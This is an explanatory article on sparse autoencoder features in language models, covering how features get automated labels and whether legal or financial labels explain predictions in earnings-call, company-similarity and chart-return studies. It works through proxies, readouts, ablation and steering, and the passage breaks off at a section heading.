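# Do sparse autoencoder features with legal or financial labels drive a model's predictions?

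## What the features are, how they get their labels and what driving a prediction means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a handful of active features from a dictionary that may hold tens of thousands or even millions. Researchers turned to SAEs because the model's neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A feature is often easier to describe than a neuron. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions early examples that responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers.

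A second language model usually writes a short description of each feature, called its label. Some labels name legal or financial subjects, such as contracts, warranties or regulatory requirements. Studies of earnings calls (the conference calls in which executives discuss a company's results with investors), financial news and legal texts have used features with such labels to explain predictions. Such an explanation rests on several separate claims, and a label alone partly supports only one of them. For example, if a feature with a label about regulation was active and the forecast was poor, regulation may have been the reason, but the label alone doesn't show that it was.

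### The activity at one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, a study of earnings calls, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next, for token $i$, as

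$$z_i^{\ell+1} = z_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Att}^{\ell}(z_i^{\ell}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(z_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Att}^{\ell}(z_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Here Att is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. To read its activity at layer 17, a researcher runs a text through the model and records each token's 4,096 numbers after that layer. After the last layer, the model turns these numbers into scores, called logits, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

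A single number from the list is seldom interpretable on its own. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of activity, with more directions than the list has numbers, and uses only a few at a time. He, Shu and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples in *Llama Scope* (2024) but still find the hypothesis a valuable framework. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions that the hypothesis describes.

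### How the autoencoder rebuilds it

The autoencoder has two parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, give the standard formulas. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of $D$ numbers at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

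This is a weighted sum of the $D$ numbers plus a constant, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero. The activation is therefore zero when the feature is off, and otherwise a positive number that gives its strength at that token. The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the activations of all $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

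Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a list of $D$ numbers that stays the same whatever the text, and $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is a constant. The activation fixes how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

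The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second adds a penalty that grows with the features' activation, so training favours solutions with few active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The language model does not change during this training. Nothing in the loss refers to law, finance or the language model's output. Training produces features that help rebuild the activity with little activation, so researchers have to investigate afterwards what a feature means to a human reader and whether it influences a prediction.

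The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is called the reconstruction error. In the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore lie outside the features, and the language model can still use it. The dictionaries also lacked features for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. Rarer concepts were less likely to have a feature, so failing to find one for an obscure legal doctrine is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the doctrine.

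Several later examples use autoencoders from Llama Scope, a collection of 256 that He et al. trained for Llama-3.1-8B. The collection covers every layer, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 features. They used Top-K autoencoders, which drop the penalty on activation and keep only the K strongest features at each token. After training, they replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, so that a feature no longer switches off just because others are stronger. They trained on SlimPajama, a general collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens. They did not fit the dictionaries specifically to contracts or earnings calls.

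He et al. also distinguish two ways of interpreting a feature: by the inputs that activate it (the encoder view) or by the direction it contributes (the decoder view). Most labels come from the encoder view. A claim that a feature drives a language model's answer is largely about the decoder view, because later layers receive the decoder direction.

### How a feature gets its label

The common labelling method comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) devised it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* for the neurons of GPT-2, a small early model, and others applied it to SAE features. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token, and select the passages with the highest activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts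 and used the top 20 for each explanation. A larger language model, the explainer, then receives those passages with the activation beside each token and writes a short description of what they have in common. The public website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions at the top left of each feature's page. According to its *SAE Features*, users can vote on a description or add their own, and some descriptions also have a quality score.

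The choice of passages shapes the label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often concise and specific but miss much of what the feature does at lower strengths. Labels based on passages from every level of activation can be too broad to mean anything. Their pipeline showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and they expected it to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Thirty-two tokens is about a sentence, while a warranty clause can be much longer, with exceptions and with definitions that appear pages earlier.

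OpenAI acknowledged a deeper limit when it published the method. The explanation covers only how a neuron depends on the input text, not how it affects later computation. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might help it count sentences. The same passages would activate the neuron in both cases, so it would get the same label.

### One entry: layer 17, feature 16137

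On Neuronpedia, feature 16137 of the larger Llama Scope dictionary at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B has the label "terms related to legal and regulatory requirements in financial contexts". An automated account named @bot requested the label, and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote it using a version of OpenAI's method. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page credits that version to OpenAI, with modifications by Johnny Lin, who added newer models.

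The page lists its text sample as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, about 3.1 million tokens. It gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.001%. If that figure refers to the same sample, the feature was active on roughly 30 tokens, or anywhere from about 16 to 47 given rounding. That is little evidence for a label with three parts (legal or regulatory, requirements, financial). The tokens could all come from a few documents about bank licensing and still produce the same label as tokens from across financial law.

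Below the label is a list of the tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours when compared directly with the model's output vocabulary. The first three are "conditions", "condition" and "timing", and the Chinese word for "condition" is close behind. These tokens would fit a text about regulatory requirements, but they would also fit a weather report. The comparison also skips all the layers after 17, so it gives only a rough indication of the feature's real effect. The explainer probably didn't see these tokens, since Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, wrote that most labelling methods show the explainer the top activations and leave out the favoured tokens. He gave the example of a feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers", although its distinguishing property was that the next token was always an 8.

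The entry doesn't show whether the feature stays inactive on financial text that has the same vocabulary but imposes no requirement, or whether it activates on a legal duty stated in plain words. It also doesn't show whether the feature activates on building regulations. If it does, "financial" is in the label only because of which examples were sampled. The page shows no quality score and no experiment on the model's output.

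A different explainer might also have written a different label. Feature 119906 of the same dictionary has two labels on Neuronpedia. gpt-4o-mini labeled it "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using another method, described it as explanatory or instructional text of the sort found in tutorials and educational material. A researcher who studies contracts, which often open by stating their purpose, might select the feature after reading the first label but not after reading the second.

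Another Neuronpedia entry has a financial label that fits poorly with the other evidence on its page. Feature 4027, at layer 14 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, is labelled "terms related to financial regulations and requirements". The tokens it promotes most are "encouraged", "encouraging" and "challenge", with "mandatory" a little lower. It is active on 0.464% of tokens, about one in 215, which seems a lot for financial regulation in a general collection of text. The evidence would better fit a feature for urging and obliging people in general, though only a test could show which reading is right.

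### What "drives the prediction" can mean

Suppose the label is right. The statement that the feature drives a prediction still has three possible meanings.

It may refer to a readout, a separate classifier that someone has fitted to the feature activations. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, summed each feature's activations over an earnings call and fitted a logistic regression to the sums. Such a readout has the form

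$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j s_j$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a positive surprise, $s_j$ is the summed activation of feature $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its fitted weight. A feature with a large weight can move this prediction a great deal. But the prediction belongs to the regression. The language model served as a reader of the transcripts, and nobody asked it for a forecast.

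"Prediction" may also refer to the language model's own output. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), for example, breaks down a model's macroeconomic forecasts into labelled economic concepts. In this sense, a feature drives a forecast if turning the feature down would change the forecast.

People also use the phrase for a claim about the world, such as the claim that new capital requirements cut a bank's profits. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on what text a language model has processed.

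Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how easily a description of the world can be mistaken for a description of the model. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and withheld body mass index. They then used two methods to divide credit for the predictions among the inputs. The first counted only what the model's formula used, and gave body mass index no credit. The second also took account of correlations in the data, and gave body mass index some credit although the model had never received it. Neither result is a mistake, because the methods answer different questions. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs the first method, because only the bank's formula matters to the refusal. A biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response may prefer the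 second, because the biologist isn't interested in the particular formula. Even then, credit based on correlations can suggest genes to test but can't establish a cause.

### The chain of claims

The reading that a named legal or financial concept lies behind a prediction needs five claims to hold:

1. The label fits the activations.
2. The feature follows the concept and not just its words.
3. The feature predicts the outcome, such as an earnings surprise.
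4. Changing the feature changes the prediction.
5. The change runs through the named concept.

If the passages that activate a feature most strongly all concern capital requirements for banks, a label about bank regulation fits them, but the feature may be responding to the word "requirements", with banking texts at the top of the list by chance. Researchers can check by testing the feature on passages that impose a duty in other words ("the bank must keep back eight cents for every dollar it lends") and on passages that use the word for something else, such as the requirements of a recipe. The feature may also miss part of its concept. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active in its place. For example, a feature for regulation might not activate whenever a text names a particular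 statute. Looking only at the passages where the feature is active would never reveal these exceptions.

A feature can detect its concept accurately without helping to predict anything. For example, executives on American earnings calls routinely begin with a legal warning about forward-looking statements. A feature that detected this warning perfectly would be active in both good and bad quarters, so it would not help tell them apart.

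A feature can predict a model's output without causing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. Activations at one layer may predict the refusals accurately, but another concept held in an earlier layer may produce both the activations and the refusals. Editing the activations could then leave the refusals unchanged. They rank evidence on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three rungs from bottom to top: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. They put automatic labels on the bottom rung because a good label predicts when a feature will be active but does not establish what the feature causes. The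 claim that a particular contract would have got a different answer without its warranty clause is counterfactual, so an average effect over a thousand contracts does not prove it.

In a readout, a feature's effect on the prediction follows from arithmetic, since adding one unit to $s_j$ always changes the log-odds by $\beta_j$. This is very little evidence, because the weight may reflect a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something else. For example, sums of activations tend to grow with the length of a call, and length may differ between struggling and healthy companies.

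The order of the chain is not strict here, because a language model may mistakenly rely on a feature that has no bearing on real earnings. An investor needs the third claim, but an auditor who only wants to know why the model gave its answer can leave it out.

A feature can change a prediction without the concept in its label being the cause. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on competitive business and financial sentences but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two are related through phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If amplifying this feature made a model's forecast for a company gloomier, a label based on the passages where it is active would attribute the change to business competition, even though the concept of war may have caused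 it. That would be a label artefact, an apparent topic that comes from how someone described the feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report a more general problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They find that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, and that amplifying one can even push the output against the intended direction. Any large enough disturbance to a model's activity will also change its output. Researchers therefore need a matched control, the same intervention on other features of similar frequency and strength, before they attribute the change to this feature, and further tests before they attribute it to the concept.

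### Attribution, ablation and steering

Three techniques supply most of the evidence about a feature's effect on a model's answer.

Attribution estimates each feature's contribution to an output from the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activity at that layer shifted very slightly. For the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$, Templeton and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by the gradient along its decoder direction,

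$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\mathrm{logit}_a - \mathrm{logit}_b\right)$$

which gives a straight-line approximation to the effect of turning the feature off.

Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero while the model runs and measures how the output changes. The later layers recompute their results from the altered activations, so ablation captures effects that a linear estimate misses, but it requires a separate run for every feature.

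In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's internal activations or strengthen it, often by clamping (fixing) the feature's activation at a high value, and measure how the output changes. Steering works even on texts where the feature was inactive, so it shows what the feature can do to an answer, but not whether it influenced the model's original answer to a given text.

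## Features chosen because they predict earnings and returns

SAE-FiRE, the earnings-call study by Zhang and colleagues, uses none of these three techniques. It ranks features by how well they predict earnings surprises, fits a classifier to the best ones and then looks up their labels. This is evidence that some features predict earnings surprises. Whether it is also evidence that the labels explain the predictions depends on how the study selected and tested the features.

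### The earnings-call study

An earnings surprise is the gap between the profit a company reports and the profit analysts expected. Zhang and colleagues measured it as

$$ES = \frac{\text{reported EPS} - \text{average forecast}}{\text{standard deviation of the forecasts}}$$

where EPS is earnings per share. If a company reports \$1.10 a share, and the forecasts average \$1.00 with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the surprise is 2. They counted 0.5 or more as positive and −0.5 or less as negative, and discarded everything in between.

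They predicted each surprise from the previous quarter's call, held about three months earlier. Analysts issued their forecasts in the month after that call, so they could already use what they had heard. To predict the surprise, a classifier has to find something in the transcript that the analysts missed or gave too little weight.

The sample has 9,324 calls from 2012 to 2014, all by American companies worth more than \$1 billion. Zhang and colleagues used 6,147 calls for training, 1,788 for validation and 1,389 for testing. They ran up to 20,000 tokens of each transcript through Gemma-2-2B and recorded the activations of 16,384 features at layer 12. They did the same with the larger Gemma-2-9B, using 131,072 features at layer 20. For each call, they added up each feature's activations across the tokens.

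They tried two ways of ranking the features. The F-test compares a feature's average sum before positive surprises, $\bar{s}_{j,+}$, with its average before negative ones, $\bar{s}_{j,-}$. Up to a constant that is the same for every feature, the score is

$$F_j \propto \frac{(\bar{s}_{j,+} - \bar{s}_{j,-})^2}{\text{variance of } s_j \text{ within the two groups}}$$

The other method trains a series of decision trees on all the features and scores each feature by how much it improves their predictions. Unlike the F-test, which scores each feature separately, the trees can pick up combinations of features. A logistic regression was then fitted to the highest-ranked features. The tree ranking gave the best results, with 1,500 features for the smaller model and 4,500 for the larger.

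| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, final token only | Logistic regression | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.737 |
| Gemma-2-2B, final token only | Neural network | 0.770 | 0.634 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 16,384 summed features | Neural network | 0.774 | 0.642 | 0.737 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 16,384 summed features | XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.782 | 0.621 | 0.716 |
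| Gemma-2-2B, best 1,500 summed features | Logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.657 | 0.743 |
| Gemma-2-9B, best 4,500 summed features | Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.668 | 0.757 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen call before a positive surprise scores higher than a randomly chosen call before a negative one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

These figures come from the first version of the paper, from 2025, which had three authors. Zhang and colleagues revised it in October 2025, and the revision has two more authors and results on three datasets. The paper they published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026 has the same five authors.

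### Accuracy and the commoner class

An accuracy of 0.793 is hard to interpret because companies beat forecasts more often than they miss them, and the first version of SAE-FiRE doesn't give the share of positive surprises. *FinCall-Surprise* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset whose team includes all three original SAE-FiRE authors, applied the same rule to 2,688 calls by companies of the same size. Positive surprises made up 79% of the calls from 2019, 86% from 2020 and 89% from 2021, so a program that always answered "positive" would have been 79% to 89% accurate, depending on the year. Shu and colleagues tested 26 language models on these calls and concluded that high accuracy was often an illusion produced by this imbalance.

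The share may have been different in 2014, but it can be roughly estimated from the scores in the table. F1 combines the fraction of calls assigned to a class that belong to it with the fraction of the class's calls that the classifier finds. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. An accuracy of 0.793 and a weighted F1 of 0.743 can occur together only if the more common class makes up between about 73% and 84% of the calls. The XGBoost scores narrow this to between about 74% and 82%, assuming that both pairs of scores come from the same calls. Always guessing the more common class would therefore have an accuracy between about 0.74 and 0.82. Both 0.793 and 0.801 fall inside that range, so the published accuracy may or may not beat a constant guess.

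The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. An AUC of 0.657 means the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive call above a randomly chosen negative one about 66% of the time. The transcripts seem to contain some information about the next earnings surprise, but not much.

The margin over the other methods is less certain. The gain over the better final-token classifier is 0.023, and the standard error of the AUC of 0.657 is about 0.017 if about a fifth of the 1,389 test calls were negative. A paired comparison on the same calls would be more precise than this suggests. But the paper is also unclear about how the testing was done. It describes both a held-out test set and five-fold cross-validation, and in one place gives the test year as 2011, a year with no calls in the sample. Differences of two or three hundredths are therefore weak evidence that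 one method is better than another.

### Where the gain comes from

Even if the gain is real, little of it may come from using sparse autoencoders. The final-token classifiers received the model's activity at the end of the transcript, where the operator or host is usually saying goodbye. The SAE classifier received a sum over the whole call, and it used a middle layer while the others used the last one. Zhang and colleagues partly credit the summing for the gain, since the final token misses much of the context.

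There is good evidence that reading the whole call improves predictions without any autoencoder. Koval, Andrews and Yan (2023) introduced this prediction task in *Forecasting Earnings Surprises from Conference Call Transcripts*. They balanced the classes, so always guessing the same class scores 50%. With FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, they reached 62.24% accuracy from the last 512 tokens of each call. They reached 73.28% by running FinBERT on every part of the call and keeping the largest value in each position of its output across the parts. Their best model read nearly the whole call and reached 76.56%.

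Koval and colleagues also reached 71.43% with decision trees trained on counts of words and two-word phrases. The SAE-FiRE comparison has no such baseline, so it's hard to tell whether a feature labelled "financial terms" adds anything to a count of financial terms.

SAE features tend to lose their advantage over the model's activations when classifiers read both from the same token. Peng and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers read the final token of each text in Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the activations directly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's reconstruction error, which leaves the classifier with less information.

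Summing alone doesn't explain the gain either. When Zhang and colleagues summed and selected features from other layers of the smaller model, the AUC was 0.632 at layer 5 and 0.635 at layer 20, about the same as for the final token. The gain appeared only at layer 12. The paper lacks a comparison with a logistic regression on the model's own layer-12 activity, summed over the same tokens. If that regression did as well, the features would still provide labels, but they would not be the reason for the accuracy.

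### The ten labels

To find out what their classifiers had picked up, Zhang and colleagues looked up the most important features on Neuronpedia. They published five for each model:

| Model | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4334 | legal terms and phrases related to contracts and warranties |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3820 | financial terms and references to wealth or monetary values |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1608 | phrases related to affirmation, recommendations, and positive evaluations |
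| Gemma-2-2B | 5096 | references to urban environments and their characteristics |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6751 | terms related to political processes and events |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36381 | topics related to regulations and their impact on the economy |
| Gemma-2-9B | 103050 | terms related to inventions and innovations in the United States |
| Gemma-2-9B | 129720 | conditional phrases and expressions of uncertainty |
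| Gemma-2-9B | 24250 | concepts related to economic supply dynamics |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54667 | specific numerical values or measurements in a scientific context |

They believed that all the features were "relevant to topics in a financial and corporate-earnings discourse". It's hard to think of a label that would fail this standard. Large American companies build apartments, run hospitals, file patents and lobby governments, and their executives talk about all of it. A feature can be relevant to earnings calls and have nothing to do with whether the next quarter's profit beats the forecast. A simple check would be to draw ten other features at random from those active on the calls and see whether readers could tell their labels from the ten in the table.

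The ten features are also a very small fraction of the 1,500 and 4,500 that the two classifiers used. The top five might contribute little to a typical prediction. The table doesn't give the features' weights, or even their signs, so a reader can't tell whether talk of contracts and warranties goes with good surprises or bad ones.

The paper uses the existing labels without testing them on earnings calls. This matters for a feature such as 54667. Earnings calls contain many numbers and usually little science, so the feature may simply respond to figures, and "scientific" may describe the web pages behind the label. The paper also does not test how removing any of the ten features would affect the classifier.

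Koval and colleagues tested legal language more directly, using word lists from a standard financial dictionary instead of features. They checked whether their best model's predictions rose or fell with the share of each kind of word in a call. Positive and negative words had strong associations in the expected directions, but the 903 litigious words had no clear association (p = 0.284). When they deleted every sentence that contained a litigious word, only 2.5% of all sentences, accuracy fell from 76.56% to 69.39%, the largest drop for any list.

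That does not prove that the model relies on legal language. Deleting the sentences with positive words, almost 22% of the total, reduced accuracy to 70.41%, and deleting the 1.3% with "constraining" words reduced it to 69.90%. It would be odd if such different amounts of text were equally important. The deletion itself may cause much of the drop, for example by changing how the model divides the call into segments. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen sentences would help show whether it does.

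### What a linear readout does reveal

A logistic regression on features has one real advantage over a language model: its predictions are easy to take apart. In the formula for a readout, $\beta_j s_j$ is exactly what feature $j$ contributes to the log-odds. Since activations are never negative, a feature with a positive weight pushes every call upwards to some degree. It usually makes more sense to compare a call with the average one:

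$$c_j = \beta_j\,(s_j - \bar{s}_j)$$

Suppose everything else in a call gives a probability of 0.55, so the log-odds are $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. If a feature contributes 0.6, the log-odds rise to 0.80, a probability of 0.69. The same contribution would raise a probability of 0.90 only to 0.94.

Because $s_j$ is a sum over tokens, a researcher can also divide $\beta_j s_j$ exactly among the tokens. They could find that most of a feature's contribution came from three paragraphs about warranty claims, or from the operator's instructions. This would be a far better way to learn what the classifier had picked up than reading a label written from other texts.

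The contributions describe only one fitted regression, and another could make the same predictions with different weights. Suppose two features, labelled "contracts" and "warranties", have identical sums on every call. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty on the squares of the weights, which splits the weight equally between identical features, so a joint contribution of 0.6 becomes 0.3 from each. Setting the contracts feature's contribution to zero lowers the log-odds by 0.3. But if someone removes that feature and fits the regression again, the warranties feature contributes nearly the whole 0.6 and the predictions hardly change, even though the original classifier used the contracts feature.

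Overlap also makes the rankings hard to interpret. The F-test would rank both of these features near the top, while the trees might use only one of them, chosen more or less by chance. If twenty features together represent a concept, each may get too small a weight to reach the top five.

Some features may also have been selected by chance. Even if none of the 16,384 features had anything to do with surprises, about 820 would pass the usual 5% significance test. Zhang and colleagues kept the 1,500 top-ranked features, regardless of significance. Good results on later calls show that the 1,500 together carry some information, but they don't show that any particular feature does.

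### An invented example of a proxy

A feature can seem to predict earnings surprises when it is only a proxy for call length. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 long calls and 60% of 1,000 short ones come before a positive surprise. A feature with a legal label has a high sum in 90% of the long calls and 10% of the short ones, because longer calls contain more of everything. Among calls of the same length, the feature has no relation to the surprise. Yet 78% of the calls with a high sum come before a positive surprise, compared with 62% of the rest.

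| | Long calls | Short calls | All calls | Positive surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature high | 900 (720 positive) | 100 (60 positive) | 1,000 | 780 (78%) |
| Feature low | 100 (80 positive) | 900 (540 positive) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

Surprises are positive for 78% of calls with a high feature value and 62% of the others. Call length accounts for the whole gap of 16 percentage points. The gap is about eight times its standard error, so the feature would do very well in an F-test. Its weight would be about 0.78 in a logistic regression with no other features, and would drop to zero if call length were added.

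Testing on later calls wouldn't expose the problem, because the legal feature will keep predicting better results as long as longer calls precede them. If companies began to hold shorter calls for some unrelated reason, the feature would stop predicting results, and anyone who had believed its label would look for a legal explanation.

In the SAE-FiRE test set, the average call has 8,818 words and the longest has 68,992. Even with the limit of 20,000 tokens, the summed activation of nearly every feature can be many times higher in some calls than in others. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove the most direct effect of length, but other proxies would remain. Companies that beat forecasts in one quarter tend to do so again, and Koval and colleagues predicted surprises with 58.33% accuracy from the previous surprise alone. A feature that activates on property companies' calls could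 therefore predict surprises if those companies had been beating forecasts. This could explain why "urban environments" appears in the table, though nobody has tested it.

Researchers can check whether a feature is a proxy for something else by comparing earnings calls of similar length from the same industry, or by adding length, industry and the previous earnings surprise to the regression. If the feature still predicts earnings, its label deserves further investigation. Otherwise, the feature is no evidence that contracts or warranties are related to earnings.

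### Grouping similar companies

In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) also summed features over long documents, but used the sums to measure how similar two companies are. They ran 27,888 annual reports from 1996 to 2020 through Llama-3.1-8B and summed the activations of 131,072 features at layer 30. They then compressed each report's sums into a vector of 4,000 numbers and grouped companies whose vectors pointed in similar directions. If the groups are meaningful, the share prices of companies in the same group should move together.

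Within groups of companies based on sparse autoencoder features, monthly returns had an average correlation of 0.359. The average was 0.231 for groups based on official industry (SIC) codes, at most 0.219 for groups based on three other text models, and 0.161 among all companies. The comparison has the same gap as SAE-FiRE's, because none of the alternatives used Llama's summed activity. The advantage could therefore come from using a larger model to process the reports.

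Molinari and colleagues went further than Zhang and colleagues in explaining their result. They set one feature to zero, recalculated the distances between the companies in a group, and used the total change as the feature's importance. This test shows which features a group depends on, but it deletes the feature only from the distance calculation, not from the language model. It also doesn't explain why the companies' share prices move together.

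The explanations can be long. For each group of companies, the researchers looked for the smallest set of features with at least half of the total importance. In the median group, this was 5% of the features, which they describe as very sparse. The median fell to 1% when they used a different method to choose how finely to divide the companies. If these percentages refer to the whole dictionary, they amount to about 6,500 and 1,300 features. Someone who reads only the first ten labels may get a fair idea of what a group has in common, but would miss most of the explanation.

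### Choosing features first and naming them afterwards

*When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful selection procedure of these studies, though it doesn't use a language model. It predicts returns from images of share-price charts. A vision model turns a chart of a stock's last 20 trading days into 384 numbers. The system then finds the 1,000 most similar past charts and averages the returns over the five days that followed each one. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 6.37 from 2001 to 2025, before trading costs.

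To find out what the model had learned, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on charts from 1993 to 2000 and then kept it fixed. For each later year, they fitted a regression on data from earlier years only to predict whether a stock would rise, and ranked the features by their share of the total weight. They took this rolling procedure from *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, which used it to predict returns from labelled news features. With this procedure, events in 2010 can't affect a feature's rank in 2005. The final list of 100 features does use hindsight, because it combines the rankings from all the years.

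The features were ranked before they were named. For each of the 100 features, the researchers looked at charts that activated it strongly and kept the feature only if those charts shared a visible pattern, which left 30. GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, then described these features and sorted them into 11 patterns, such as "Sustained Uptrend" and "Isolated Upward Spike".

So 70 of the 100 most predictive features had no consistent pattern that a person could see. This result comes from charts, and the proportion for earnings call transcripts could be very different. But it shows that a feature can be useful for prediction without being easy to describe. SAE-FiRE looked up existing labels, so its procedure had no step that could reveal that a feature lacked a consistent pattern.

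Chen and colleagues also tested whether the patterns mattered by leaving out the stocks that most strongly showed each one. No single pattern explains much of the performance. Leaving out the Isolated Upward Spike lowered the Sharpe ratio the most, from 6.37 to 5.90, while leaving out one kind of downtrend raised it to 6.64.

They then steered the model by moving the representation of every current chart away from a chosen feature's direction. They left the historical charts unchanged and searched for similar charts again. For a feature of the "High-Volatility Range" pattern, the strongest setting cut the ratio to 2.32. This is better evidence of influence than anything in SAE-FiRE, since the change goes through the system that makes the forecast. However, the weakest setting had almost no effect for some features, and the strongest moves every chart's representation a long way, including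 those of charts that never showed the pattern.

In the same study, the researchers also steered along 11 features chosen because they matched textbook chart patterns, which gives some idea of how much of the damage is specific to the features chosen for predicting returns. At the strongest setting, the average ratio fell to 4.72 with the chart-pattern features and to 3.45 with the four return features. More than half of the fall therefore also occurs with features chosen for a different reason. Some of the chart-pattern features were also good predictors, so random directions of the same size would be a cleaner control.

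### Features as hypotheses about the world

A reasonable reply to much of this criticism is that someone who studies earnings may not care how a classifier works or whether a feature is a faithful part of Gemma-2. They may only want ideas about what to look for in a transcript. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good for finding concepts that nobody had thought of, though SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer.

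Movva and others studied news headlines and speeches in Congress. They selected the features that predict an outcome, such as how many readers engage with a headline, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

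Once researchers have put a hypothesis into words, people or a language model can mark each text for the concept itself, and the researchers can test those marks against the outcome without using the activations. If the label was wrong, or the feature missed half the cases, the test will probably fail, so the error does little harm.

The SAE-FiRE table can be read as a list of ten untested hypotheses. For example, a researcher could test the feature labelled "conditional phrases and expressions of uncertainty" by marking hedged statements in a new set of calls and checking whether they precede good or bad surprises. The answer isn't obvious. Koval and colleagues found that calls with more weak modal words, such as "may" and "depends", got more favourable predictions from their model (p = 0.017), and suggested that such words may reflect honest expectations. That result would still need to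 be tested against actual earnings.

Marking the texts directly avoids wrong labels, but the marked content could still be a proxy for something else. In the invented example, if the legal feature's label were perfectly accurate, a reader who marked the same 2,000 calls for legal content would find the same 78% and 62%, and length would still be the reason. The hypothesis has to be tested on new calls, controlling for length, industry and past surprises. Even if it passed, it would be a finding about companies and what their executives say, not about how a language model makes a forecast.

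## Tests of whether a feature's label fits the feature

A label is a prediction about which texts will activate a feature, so researchers can test it on texts that the explainer never saw. These tests provide evidence about the first two claims in the chain, that the label fits the activations and that the feature responds to the concept and not just to its words.

### Scoring a label

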